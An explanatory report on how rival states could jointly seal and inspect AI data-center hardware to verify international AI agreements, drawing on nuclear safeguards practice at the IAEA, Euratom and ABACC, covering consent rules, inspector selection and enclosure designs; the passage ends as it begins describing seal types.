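# Shared custody of sealed AI computing hardware: seals, inspections and disputes between states

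## Sealed AI hardware and the problem of shared custody

Shared custody of sealed AI hardware is a proposed way for rival states to check that they are keeping to an agreed limit on artificial intelligence. The computers stay in the country that owns them and keep running inside closed housings. Two or more parties put their own seals on each housing, so that nobody can open it, whether to replace a failed part or to tamper, without the others finding out. The model is nuclear inspection, where such seals are routine.

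### The hardware, and why states would seal it

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used in AI models, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for months. Technicians mount the chips on trays and slide the trays into racks, which are cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe that supply power, cooling and cabling. They then wire neighboring racks into larger groups called pods. To illustrate the scale, this report uses an invented data center, the example site, with 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, or 100,800 chips in total. The racks are grouped into 175 pods of eight, so each pod holds 576 chips.

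States might want to limit what happens on AI hardware because some of the risks cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the example of a rule that developers must test future models for how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. A state that follows such a rule while its rival secretly ignores it may fall behind and gain little safety in return, so states may refuse to sign unless they can check on each other. Late in the Cold War, for example, new ways of verifying missiles made more deals politically possible, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed.

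That history comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The report also explains why chips are the natural thing to control. AI needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is a physical asset. A missing rack of chips is easier to notice than a copied file, because copying leaves the original in place. Satellites and spies can give a rough picture of how many data centers a country is building, but they do not reliably reveal which computations run inside. To learn that reliably, the inspecting party (the state or international body entitled to check) needs the cooperation of the host state, on whose territory the hardware stands.

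In most proposals, the host cooperates by letting the inspecting party install instruments. These might be network taps, which record the data passing between chips, or meters that measure electric power. The inspectors compare the readings with what the host has declared. The readings are useful only while the instruments stay connected to the chips they are supposed to monitor. A technician who can open a rack unobserved can run a second cable around the tap or carry a tray of chips to an undeclared building. Seals are meant to keep chips, cables and instruments in the arrangement that the inspectors last saw.

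### Two fears

The inspecting party fears that the host will alter the hardware and cheat. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government acts in concert with all its domestic companies and has the best hacking capabilities in the world. Cankaya thinks the hardest kind of cheating to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, since only the work is illicit and both the chips and the model match what was declared.

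Cankaya gives equal weight to the host's fear that the inspecting party may also be a government colluding with its companies, and may want the host's secrets. These are its code, its training data and above all the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the host has reason to suspect spying when an inspector spends ten minutes alone behind an open rack door.

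Sealed hardware could also be vulnerable to sabotage. Some proposed enclosures are tamper-responsive, meaning that interference triggers an automatic action, such as erasing a cryptographic key that the machines need to run. A rival able to trigger that action at will could shut down a data center during a crisis. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action before it takes effect.

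These fears are hard to settle together because most remedies for one aggravate the other. Giving inspectors more access makes it harder for the host to cheat but easier for the inspectors to steal. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Shared custody eases part of this tradeoff. If the host and its rival both put seals on the same door, neither can open it alone, and both sides watch every opening. Shared custody does not limit what inspectors may see or carry away once the door is open, so that requires separate rules.

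### What the nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the most experience with seals. Its inspectors verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They rely mainly on accountancy. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors count, weigh and measure the material to check the declaration. Seals and cameras supplement this work. Once inspectors have measured the contents of a cask and sealed it, they don't need to measure them again at the next visit if the seal is intact. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of seals has been falling. The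 IAEA counted 26,000 in 2023, and its *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology Demonstrated* gives a figure of 27,900 for 2021.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections on all their peaceful nuclear material. It puts no such duty on the five recognized nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. An AI agreement would need to bind both of those countries to be worth having, so it would require more of them than this precedent does.

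### What a seal shows

A seal is a uniquely identifiable device that shows whether anyone has opened a closure. Anyone with a pair of cutters can remove most seals but cannot easily put the same one back. The agency's newest passive seal, a disc of aluminum and polycarbonate no larger than a coin, has patterns etched into its parts so that a replacement would not match.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes a sealing system as having three components: the container, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself. Inspectors must examine all three, because a pod at the example site could have a flawless seal on its door and a loose panel at the back.

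Custody of sealed AI hardware is narrower than possession. The host state and its companies own and run the machines. A custodian is any party whose seal, key or consent is legally required to open an enclosure. Custody gives each such party a share of control over opening the enclosure, but no claim to the chips.

The custodians are trying to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals and cameras that nothing has changed since the last full check. The record starts with a baseline inspection, in which the parties jointly check the contents just before the first sealing. If they seal the wrong hardware, or hardware with a hidden modification, the seals and cameras will not reveal the mistake.

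Recent nuclear cases show that inspectors can lose track of material when they lose access to it. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General (2026) told its board that, after almost a year without access to the Iranian sites hit in the attacks of June 2025, the agency "has lost continuity of knowledge" of the material declared there. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors still could not enter key sites by mid-November. In Ukraine, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), cameras, unattended monitors and remote data collection helped to maintain continuity at facilities that inspectors had trouble reaching. Equipment can bridge a gap in visits if it survives and its data still reach inspectors.

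An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the closure it secures, but it does not show what the chips computed. A sealed pod with power and a network connection can train a forbidden model as readily as a permitted one. Only instruments inside or beside the enclosure can provide evidence of what the chips did.

A broken seal is also limited as evidence. According to the IAEA's glossary, an anomaly (an observation that does not fit the declared state of affairs) does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Inspectors resolve it by measuring the material again. If uranium has sat unwatched for a month, they can reweigh it, and if the full amount is there, they have answered the most important question. Remeasuring is less useful for AI hardware. Inspectors can recount the 576 chips in a pod and look for new cables, but a full count does not reveal what the chips computed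 during the month, which a rival may care about more than the chips themselves. A gap in continuity may therefore mean losing information that no later inspection can recover.

### The cheat who must not be caught

Seals are meant for a state that wants to cheat without being caught, so they can be useful even though any seal can be cut and a skilled state can perhaps forge one. Cankaya calls such a state a covert adversary, a term borrowed from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Seals won't stop an openly hostile state, which can cut every one in the building in an afternoon, though everyone will know. A state that wants to break the agreement while appearing to keep it has a harder task, because a single discovery can ruin its plan.

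Write *p* for the probability that the others detect the cheating, *C* for what detection would cost the cheat, and *G* for the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

A low chance of discovery per pod can still deter a host that needs to open many pods. Suppose that opening one pod at the example site carries a 10% chance of discovery. To deter the host from opening a single pod, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain. But one pod's 576 chips may be too few to matter. A host that wants 5,760 chips has to open ten pods. If the risks are independent, the chance of discovery rises to about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and a penalty of a little over one and a half times the total gain is enough to deter the host.

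That calculation depends heavily on the chances of detection being independent. Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse its attacks in secret on replicas of the monitoring equipment, and would use only those that had proved reliable. A method that beats one seal may then beat ten seals of the same make, and the 65% falls back toward 10%. The usual remedy is to combine different kinds of defenses, such as cameras, guards and seals of different designs, so that the intruder has to defeat all of them on every attempt. *C*, the host's loss if discovered, is also less certain than it looks. If the host can plausibly blame a damaged seal on a careless technician, discovery does it little harm, so any agreement needs a procedure for telling faults from deliberate tampering.

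### Where things stand in late 2026

Several proposed designs differ in how much they depend on the enclosure. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, depend on it heavily. Each would pair an auditable processor, which monitors how the AI chips are used, with a secure enclosure that protects against physical tampering. Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building a separate, mutually verified data center where sensitive checks can run without exposing secrets. They judge that compliance with rules on data-center computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

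Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to interviews and whistleblower programs. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. The technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances, and engineers still have to design and manufacture suitable tamper-proof server enclosures, among other things.

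Cankaya expects the least from seals. In the draft, Cankaya treats them as a helpful layer, doubts that full protection against a highly capable state will come soon, if ever, and therefore assumes continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or even vetted guards. The tradeoff is meant to yield a system that states could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. For an agreement signed in the next few years, it seems safer to assume that seals will need such monitoring, given the work that Baker and colleagues list as unfinished.

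No state appears to have agreed to joint sealing of AI hardware, or to have tested it with another. The two leading AI powers have made diplomatic progress on other matters, but it falls far short of letting a rival's inspectors seal racks. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published the same month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries can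 accept will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities.

### The example site and its custodians

Three custodians share the example site. The first is the host state, whose companies own the 100,800 chips and run them around the clock. It keeps its own seal on each enclosure because it fears a visitor might copy or plant something. The second is a rival state, which has accepted the same limits at home and wants to know that the host is not training a forbidden model or moving chips elsewhere. The third is a secretariat, the permanent international staff that would run inspections under the agreement. It owns no AI hardware and answers to all the member states. Other combinations of custodians are possible, and states would have to negotiate which one to use.

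Even a small group of custodians needs many seals. If each custodian puts one seal on every pod, the site needs 525. If the parties seal every rack instead, it needs 4,200. Checking each of those once a year would mean verifying about a sixth as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025.

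## Deciding which states and bodies hold custody

The example site's three custodians, the host, the rival and the secretariat, could divide power in several ways. Each could hold a veto over every opening, any two could overrule the third, or one could do all the sealing on behalf of the others. States will probably judge an arrangement by who can open an enclosure alone, who can prevent an opening, and which parties would have to conspire to get inside without the rest finding out.

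The host can always break in by force, so "opening" an enclosure here means opening it under the agreed rules. A conspiracy defeats an arrangement if its members can get into the enclosure without leaving evidence that the honest parties could find.

### How many custodians must agree

Suppose that *n* custodians share an enclosure and that at least *k* of them must consent before anyone opens it. This is called *k*-of-*n* consent. Any *k* custodians can open the enclosure together, so *k* of them can also conspire to open it. An opening fails once *n* − *k* + 1 custodians withhold consent, because fewer than *k* then remain. With three custodians the options are:

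| Rule | Custodians needed to open | Custodians needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of custodians, any change that makes conspiracy harder makes obstruction easier by the same amount. Only adding custodians can make both harder. If the rule has to withstand *c* conspirators and *a* absentees, *k* must be larger than *c* and no larger than *n* − *a*, which requires at least *a* + *c* + 1 custodians. Withstanding one conspirator and one absentee takes three custodians and a 2-of-3 rule, while withstanding two conspirators and one absentee takes four custodians and a 3-of-4 rule.

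An electronic lock can enforce such a rule by staying shut until it receives *k* valid digital signatures. With ordinary seals, the parties only promise to follow the rule, and a broken seal reveals a breach afterwards.

If coolant starts leaking inside one pod at the example site while the rival's representative is away, the pod has to stay shut under 3-of-3 consent. The host can cut the pod's power from outside, but its 576 chips, about 0.6% of the site, then stand idle. If the rival stays away for three days, the host loses 41,472 chip-hours. The host could tolerate that once, but the rival can be absent whenever it likes, and since hardware keeps failing, a long boycott would close the site pod by pod. Under 2-of-3 consent, the host and the secretariat can open the pod at once, but they have to cut the rival's seal to do so. When the rival returns, it has to decide whether to believe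 the record the other two made.

Some invented probabilities illustrate the tradeoff. Assume that the host is always present and that each of the other two custodians has an authorized person on hand 95% of the time, independently of the other. Under 3-of-3, an urgent repair has to wait whenever either is missing, about 9.8% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Under 2-of-3, it waits only when both are missing, or 0.25% of the time (0.05²). Now suppose that the host has a 5% chance of being able to corrupt each of the two, again independently. Then 2-of-3 fails if either is corrupt (9.8%), and 3-of-3 fails only if both are (0.25%). A host will tend to worry about delayed repairs, and a rival about corrupt custodians.

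A plain 2-of-3 rule also treats the custodians as interchangeable, so the rival and the secretariat could open the host's pods over the host's objection. A host that fears for its model weights is unlikely to agree to that. The rule could instead require consent from the host and at least one other custodian.

For the example site, a reasonable compromise would be to require all three custodians for planned openings, and the host plus one other for listed emergencies such as fire or a coolant leak. After an emergency opening, the pod would stay disconnected until the absent custodian had examined it or 72 hours had passed, whichever came first. The host could then lose at most 41,472 chip-hours per pod because of an absent rival, and the rival would have a fair chance to look inside before the chips were used again.

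### The main arrangements

None of the arrangements below allows one party to open an enclosure alone, but in all of them the party that controls the building can open one by force. That party is the host, except at a neutral site, where it is the neutral state.

| Arrangement | Who can block an opening | Collusion that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Host keeps possession under foreign seals | The host, or any state with a seal on the door | The host and every state with a seal |
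| One international inspectorate seals for everyone | The host or the inspectorate | The host and the inspectorate |
| Two inspectorates share one seal, and either may act for both | The host, or both inspectorates together | The host and whichever inspectorate handles the seal |
| Two inspectorates each apply their own seal | The host or either inspectorate | The host and both inspectorates |
| Rivals inspect each other | The host or the rival | The host and the rival, at the expense of third states |
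| Hardware stands at a neutral site | The neutral state, or any party with a seal | The neutral state and every party with a seal |
| Nested enclosures, each layer made by a different bloc | Any bloc with a layer | All the blocs with a layer |
| Mixed guard teams | Any party that withholds its guards | The guards of every party on one shift |

Leaving the hardware with the host under foreign seals is the easiest arrangement to start, since it needs no new organization, but it scales badly as more states take part. If five foreign states each sealed every pod at the example site, there would be 875 foreign seals and five foreign vetoes, and the host would have to admit five foreign delegations. A single international inspectorate would need only 175 seals and one delegation, but every other state would have to rely on inspectors it does not control. A host that corrupted the right inspectors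 would deceive all of those states at once.

Having two inspectorates work side by side partly addresses that weakness. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades in Europe and South America, and their experience is the best available evidence on how to share seals without giving up independent judgment.

### How Euratom and the IAEA share the work

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectorate, which checks nuclear material throughout the European Union. The IAEA inspects many of the same plants. A treaty from the 1970s governs their cooperation (*Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark*, published in the Latvian law database Likumi.lv). Under the treaty, Euratom applies its own safeguards and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly through independent measurements.

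The treaty's protocol requires Euratom to send the IAEA a list of the numbers and types of items it will check before an inspection. The IAEA uses statistical sampling to decide which inspections to attend, and the two bodies agree in advance on how to choose random samples. On site, IAEA inspectors are supposed to mainly watch the Euratom inspectors. They may do other checks if they find this essential and urgent, could not otherwise achieve the purpose of the visit, and could not have foreseen the need. Samples for both bodies come from the same randomly selected batches. Euratom then gives the IAEA its working papers from the inspections that IAEA staff attended and its reports on the others. The IAEA may put its own seals on containers if the detailed arrangements for a facility provide for them.

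In practice this required a lot of people. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, gives figures in inspection days (one inspector on site for up to eight hours). Two plants making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel took 650 and 400 IAEA inspection days, and a uranium fuel plant took 450. In 1990 the two bodies together probably took more than 600 samples for analysis, about twice as many as they needed. They were also developing separate video surveillance systems. Euratom's account, *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997), reports that a joint review in 1991 found that the IAEA was inspecting far more intensively inside the European Union than outside it and wasting its resources.

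In 1992 the two bodies replaced these arrangements with the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person". One inspector, from either body, does a task that two used to do or watch, and quality checks let the other body rely on the result. At ordinary power reactors, one inspector from either body can carry out the quarterly visits between annual inventories.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe how this works for surveillance cameras in sealed housings. Euratom's inspectors can install and remove the units without the IAEA present. A device fitted to each unit records where the unit has been, so the IAEA can confirm that it watched the right place, and tamper-indicating features are meant to expose interference. Staff from both bodies then review the recordings together in Luxembourg. One body may therefore handle the equipment alone, but both see the evidence and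 draw their own conclusions. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time, told its board that a genuine partnership would be acceptable, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks".

Inspection work fell sharply under the new approach. One German fuel plant went from 450 inspection days a year to 65. Across the Euratom states concerned, the IAEA's effort fell from about 3,000 days a year to about 1,200, although two large facilities also shut down in that period, so the new approach accounts for only part of the drop. Sharing has since come to include software. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it had authorized a data-review package, developed jointly with the European Commission, for more than 20 additional facilities in a year. Regional and national authorities also supply cameras for joint use.

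One drawback of joint-use seals is the loss of redundancy. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one seal gives a 10% chance of catching an intruder. Two seals of independent design raise that to 19% (1 − 0.9²), while a joint-use seal leaves it at 10%, however many inspectorates rely on the result. The European arrangement also depends on a good deal of trust. Euratom and the IAEA disagree about workload and authority, but neither expects the other to help a member state build a bomb. Under the treaty, the IAEA must still consider how independent the plant operators are of Euratom's safeguards when it decides how much to inspect.

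At the example site, the rival and the secretariat are the natural parties to share seals. The secretariat could make the daily rounds for both, as long as the rival could examine removed seals and raw recordings itself. A joint-use seal between the rival and the host's own inspectors would make little sense, because the host is the party under suspicion.

### How ABACC and the IAEA share the work

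Argentina and Brazil are a closer match for rival states. In 1990 they began to design a common system of nuclear controls, and at first they planned no new agency. A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* recalls that each country's nuclear energy commission was going to inspect the other country directly. By July 1991 the two governments had instead created a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

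The agency kept the core of the first plan, in which Argentine inspectors inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors inspect Argentine ones. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), a commission with two members from each country supervises the work, and a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians directs it. The top two officials, the secretary and the deputy, swap roles every year. Each country nominates employees of its nuclear industry as inspectors, and the commission appoints them. The secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. In 2023 they spent 340 inspector-days inspecting 76 facilities, and the agency applied 862 seals and used 39 cameras.

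ABACC and the IAEA inspect jointly. According to ABACC's website, the inspectors collect their equipment and metal seals from the agency before a mission. The plant operator accompanies them throughout the visit. Afterwards they write a report, enter the data in the agency's inspection database and return both the unused seals and those they removed. The agency can therefore account for each seal it issued, and the plant keeps none of the removed ones. Returning every seal in this way would be worth copying at any sealed data center.

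The two bodies share other evidence too. Their inspectors audit a plant's accounts together, using software that ABACC developed, and ABACC's *Our Work* lists joint training in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants. The two bodies also share some surveillance cameras. Equipment at four nuclear power plants reports its own condition to headquarters, so that technicians can correct faults before they cause a gap in the record. Even a nervous host might accept such reports, since they need reveal only whether a camera or seal is working.

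ABACC and the IAEA still reach separate verdicts on different questions. ABACC decides whether Argentina and Brazil have kept their promises to each other. The IAEA applies full safeguards in both countries under a second agreement and would refer a case of non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, according to NTI, a nonprofit organization that works on nuclear risks. The preamble to ABACC's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* treats the two countries' common system as the basis for the IAEA's work and lists avoiding unnecessary duplication as a shared aim. But coordination takes effort. In 2023, ABACC held 29 meetings with the IAEA and the national authorities, in addition to the formal committees.

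The IAEA's presence also guards against collusion, the main risk of reciprocal inspection. Two neighbors could agree to inspect each other leniently, and third countries would have no way of knowing. The same worry would arise if the United States and China inspected only each other and then assured other countries that all was well.

### Reciprocal inspection, neutral sites, nested enclosures and mixed guards

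Missile treaties show that rivals can inspect each other without an agency in between. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and each side kept a resident team outside one of the other's missile factories. Both sides had missiles to count, so each had a reason to treat the other's inspectors as it wanted its own to be treated. That reason is weaker if one state has far more sealed hardware than the other, or cares less about being inspected.

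At a neutral site, neither rival controls the building, so neither can expel the other's inspectors or surround the place with its own police. But the neutral state, as custodian, could cut off the electricity, seize the hardware, or give one side an hour alone with the other side's seals. The size of the example site is another obstacle. Its 1,400 racks would draw 168 megawatts before cooling, assuming 120 kilowatts a rack, a plausible figure for racks of 72 chips. Few companies would agree to run their main business in a foreign country for the sake of a treaty. A neutral location seems better suited to a small facility. Harack and colleagues discuss it as an option for their mutually verified data center, which would leave most of the chips in their home countries.

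A different fear is that whoever designed an enclosure knows a secret way in. To address this, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose placing several enclosures one inside the other, with a different bloc designing and producing each. An intruder who knows the weakness of one layer still has to get through the next. They also suggest passing every output through two of the processors that monitor the AI chips, one from each bloc. The device could lock if the outputs did not match. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed that the blocs would not collude.

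Aarne and Petrie think this would work best with only two blocs, and they accept that it would cost more. In their example, overhead rises from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chips, which they don't think rules the arrangement out. That would reach the 10% ceiling Cankaya sets for such a system. Duplicating the processors also means that a fault in either one could stop the chips. In a cheaper variant, each bloc makes the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which gives it a strong reason to build something its rival cannot open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the monitoring processors, because a bloc that built those for its rival could hide a flaw in them and later use it to restrict the rival's chips.

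In a mixed guard team, guards from every custodian watch the site and one another around the clock. This is attractive if, as Cankaya suspects, seals alone will not stop a capable state. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, assuming each works 220 eight-hour shifts a year, so three custodians that each keep one guard on duty need about 15 people in total. ABACC's entire inspection effort in 2023 would staff one post for less than four months.

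Single guards are also fairly easy to corrupt. If the host bribes one of the rival's five guards, that guard will be on duty for a fifth of all shifts. Suppose the rival instead posts two guards at a time, drawn at random from ten. If the host bribes two of the ten, they will serve together on only one shift in 45, or about 24 shifts a year. The host also cannot plan far ahead if the rival draws the names at the last minute. Doubling the guards thus makes shifts with only bribed guards about nine times rarer, but the risk is still not negligible.

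### An international body or the rival's own inspectors

One argument for direct inspection is that a state can be more confident in what its own experts find with its own instruments, because it doesn't have to take anyone else's word for it. The state can also act on a suspicion without first persuading an international staff, some of whom come from countries friendly to the host. These are serious advantages for a rival that believes its survival may depend on what the inspectors find.

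The host regards the same inspectors as intelligence officers, and it may be right. An international body can at least impose rules on them. The treaty published on Likumi.lv forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to any state, organization or person, with a narrow exception for its board and for staff who need the information. If Euratom regards some design information as particularly sensitive, IAEA inspectors can examine it on Euratom's premises but not take it away. A data center could treat its cabling plans the same way. Such rules sometimes fail. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to *The New York Times* that American spies had worked under cover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Using international inspectors therefore gives a host limited reassurance unless the rules also restrict what they may carry in and out.

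Staffing is harder for an international body. The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors lasts six months, and 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025. A class of that size could keep about two posts filled around the clock. The agency also limits most professional staff to about seven years, so it regularly loses experienced people as it brings in new ones. A secretariat for AI hardware would have to pay enough to recruit engineers whom chip companies and AI laboratories also want.

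ABACC avoids much of this expense by borrowing staff. In *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, a paper from the 1990s, Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues, who were officials of ABACC and the two national authorities, report that the agency managed with ten permanent technical staff because the two countries supplied inspectors, laboratories and maintenance. They argue that mutual inspection gives access to the best experts in both countries, and that a small body can tailor its procedures to each plant. They were describing their own organization, so a favorable account is to be expected, but the small headquarters has lasted for three decades.

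Borrowing inspectors from industry would be much riskier with AI. ABACC considers it an advantage that its inspectors work in the nuclear industry, because they understand what they are inspecting. An engineer on loan from a leading AI company would also understand the host's network layout and could use the design soon after returning to work. Borrowed inspectors should probably come from government laboratories or universities, or accept a long ban on working for competitors.

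International inspectors aren't guaranteed entry either. In February 2026, the IAEA reported that Iran had told it in writing that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after threats and acts of aggression, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The party that holds the building can turn away an international inspector as easily as one sent by another state, though the diplomatic consequences may be worse.

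A mixture along ABACC's lines looks more promising than custody by a secretariat alone or by the rival alone. The secretariat would handle the seals and the daily presence, so fewer foreign officers would be in the building. The rival would keep its own seal on each pod and the right to attend planned openings, so it would never depend entirely on the secretariat's word. This costs more than a single inspectorate, but the host would have to corrupt two separate organizations, and third countries would have a witness who belongs to neither side.

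### Choosing and rejecting inspectors

Every arrangement that sends foreigners into a data center has to settle which foreigners are allowed in. Hosts will insist on some right to refuse people, but a host with an unlimited right to refuse can stop inspections altogether by rejecting everyone.

Under the Euratom treaty, the head of the IAEA proposes each inspector in writing, giving the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. Euratom has 30 days to accept or refuse, and if it refuses, the IAEA proposes someone else. Euratom can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the IAEA's board considers the matter. Once an inspector is on the list, the states must grant any visa the inspector needs as quickly as possible. They may send people to accompany inspectors, as long as this does not delay the inspectors.

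When a rival inspects directly, the host is more likely to refuse particular inspectors, and its refusals are harder to judge. A host may have good reason to think an engineer works for an intelligence service but be unable to explain why without exposing its own spies. A sensible rule would therefore let the host refuse a name without giving reasons, but limit when and how often it may do so. At the example site, the host might have 30 days to strike up to a third of the names from a proposed list. After that, it could exclude a listed inspector only for misconduct, and never on the day of a visit.

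The list also needs spare names, because people fall ill, change jobs or lose the host's approval. In 2023 ABACC had 100 designated inspectors and called on 54 of them. At that ratio, the example site would need about 19 approved names for ten outside inspectors to work there in a typical year. If the host rejects a third of the names proposed, the secretariat and the rival would have to propose about 28 people between them before the first seal is applied.

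## Choosing the enclosure boundary and the seals

The count of 525 seals at the example site assumes that the parties enclose whole pods. They could instead enclose each chip, tray or rack, or seal the room and leave the racks inside it open. Small enclosures confine hidden work to a few chips but need many seals. Large enclosures need fewer seals, but instruments at the enclosure wall cannot record data that the chips inside exchange with each other.

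### From a single chip to a whole room

The table assumes four chips to a tray, five rooms of equal size, one opening in each enclosure and one seal from each of the three custodians. The last column shows how long the chips in one enclosure would take to perform 10^25 operations if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

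| Boundary | Enclosures | Seals | Chips in each | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,800 | 302,400 | 1 | 317 years |
| Tray | 25,200 | 75,600 | 4 | 79 years |
| Rack | 1,400 | 4,200 | 72 | 4.4 years |
| Pod | 175 | 525 | 576 | 201 days |
| Room | 5 | 15 | 20,160 | 6 days |

A hidden training run of that size inside one rack would probably be obsolete before it finished. One pod could complete it in under seven months but would do none of its declared work in that time.

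Enclosing each chip confines hidden work best but is the hardest option to build. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne note that a leading chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure wall can fit between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well, or it can surround both and let the heat out another way. All the data cables are outside the wall, so the chip should encrypt everything it sends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fastest links between chips would use roughly 3% of a chip's computing power. They also estimate that chips with built-in verification hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's design work to displace older chips from leading AI work.

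Trays and racks come in standard sizes, so engineers could design housings for them sooner. Liquid coolant can enter through protected tubes, or circulate in a closed loop inside the wall and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Air cooling is harder because it needs holes in the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, while a radio sensor checks the foam's shape. They would prefer never to reopen a closed enclosure. That would be practical only if failures were extremely rare or the enclosure held spare chips, and the more chips it holds, the more likely one is to need repair.

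MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes an enclosure for a pod of eight racks, the same size as the pods at the example site. Sheet metal covers at least five faces. Cables, cooling water and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, and doors let technicians in. Power cables and water pipes can also carry hidden signals, so the design adds filters to the cables and grounds the pipes to the enclosure walls. MIRI estimates that the materials for the whole defense, including sensors and jammers, would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price.

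The estimate is low partly because the design tolerates a leak of a few kilobits per second. At five kilobits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. According to MIRI, a pod that answers users' requests needs only a few gigabits per second of legitimate traffic for that purpose, which is cheap to monitor. But operators often split this work between two pods joined by much faster links, and training across pods can require extremely fast connections. The parties would have to monitor those links as well or forbid them.

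A tap on the pod wall can record everything the 576 chips receive from outside, though not what they send each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes, short fingerprints that commit the host to the data without revealing them. An auditor can later demand the data behind a particular hash. The host would therefore have to account for the data entering a pod even though nobody had watched the computation inside.

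Sealing a room is different because technicians walk in and out every day. Seals suit emergency exits and equipment hatches, but a working door needs cameras and a guarded checkpoint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to prevent chip theft if the parties could monitor them jointly, and that joint monitoring could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors could count chips by their unique identifiers within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, proposes extending digital checks of individual machines to an entire data center, with verifiable entry controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

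Nuclear inspectors sometimes use laser curtains, which detect intrusions into a defined space, instead of sealing each cask of spent fuel. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed them at five facilities in four states. A data hall has far more foot traffic than a fuel store, so technicians would constantly set off a curtain unless it covered only a locked part of the hall.

For the example site, sealing the pod looks like the best compromise, with cameras watching the surrounding room as an outer layer. Sealing individual racks would confine hidden work much better but would require eight times as many seals and a monitored connection at every rack. If the taps are mounted just inside the pod wall, the pod's three seals protect them too.

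### How the main seals work

Most seals use a loop of wire or optical fiber. An inspector threads it through the closure and locks the ends into a small body that nobody should be able to reopen without leaving a trace. At a later visit, the inspector checks that the loop is intact and that the seal has not been replaced with a copy.

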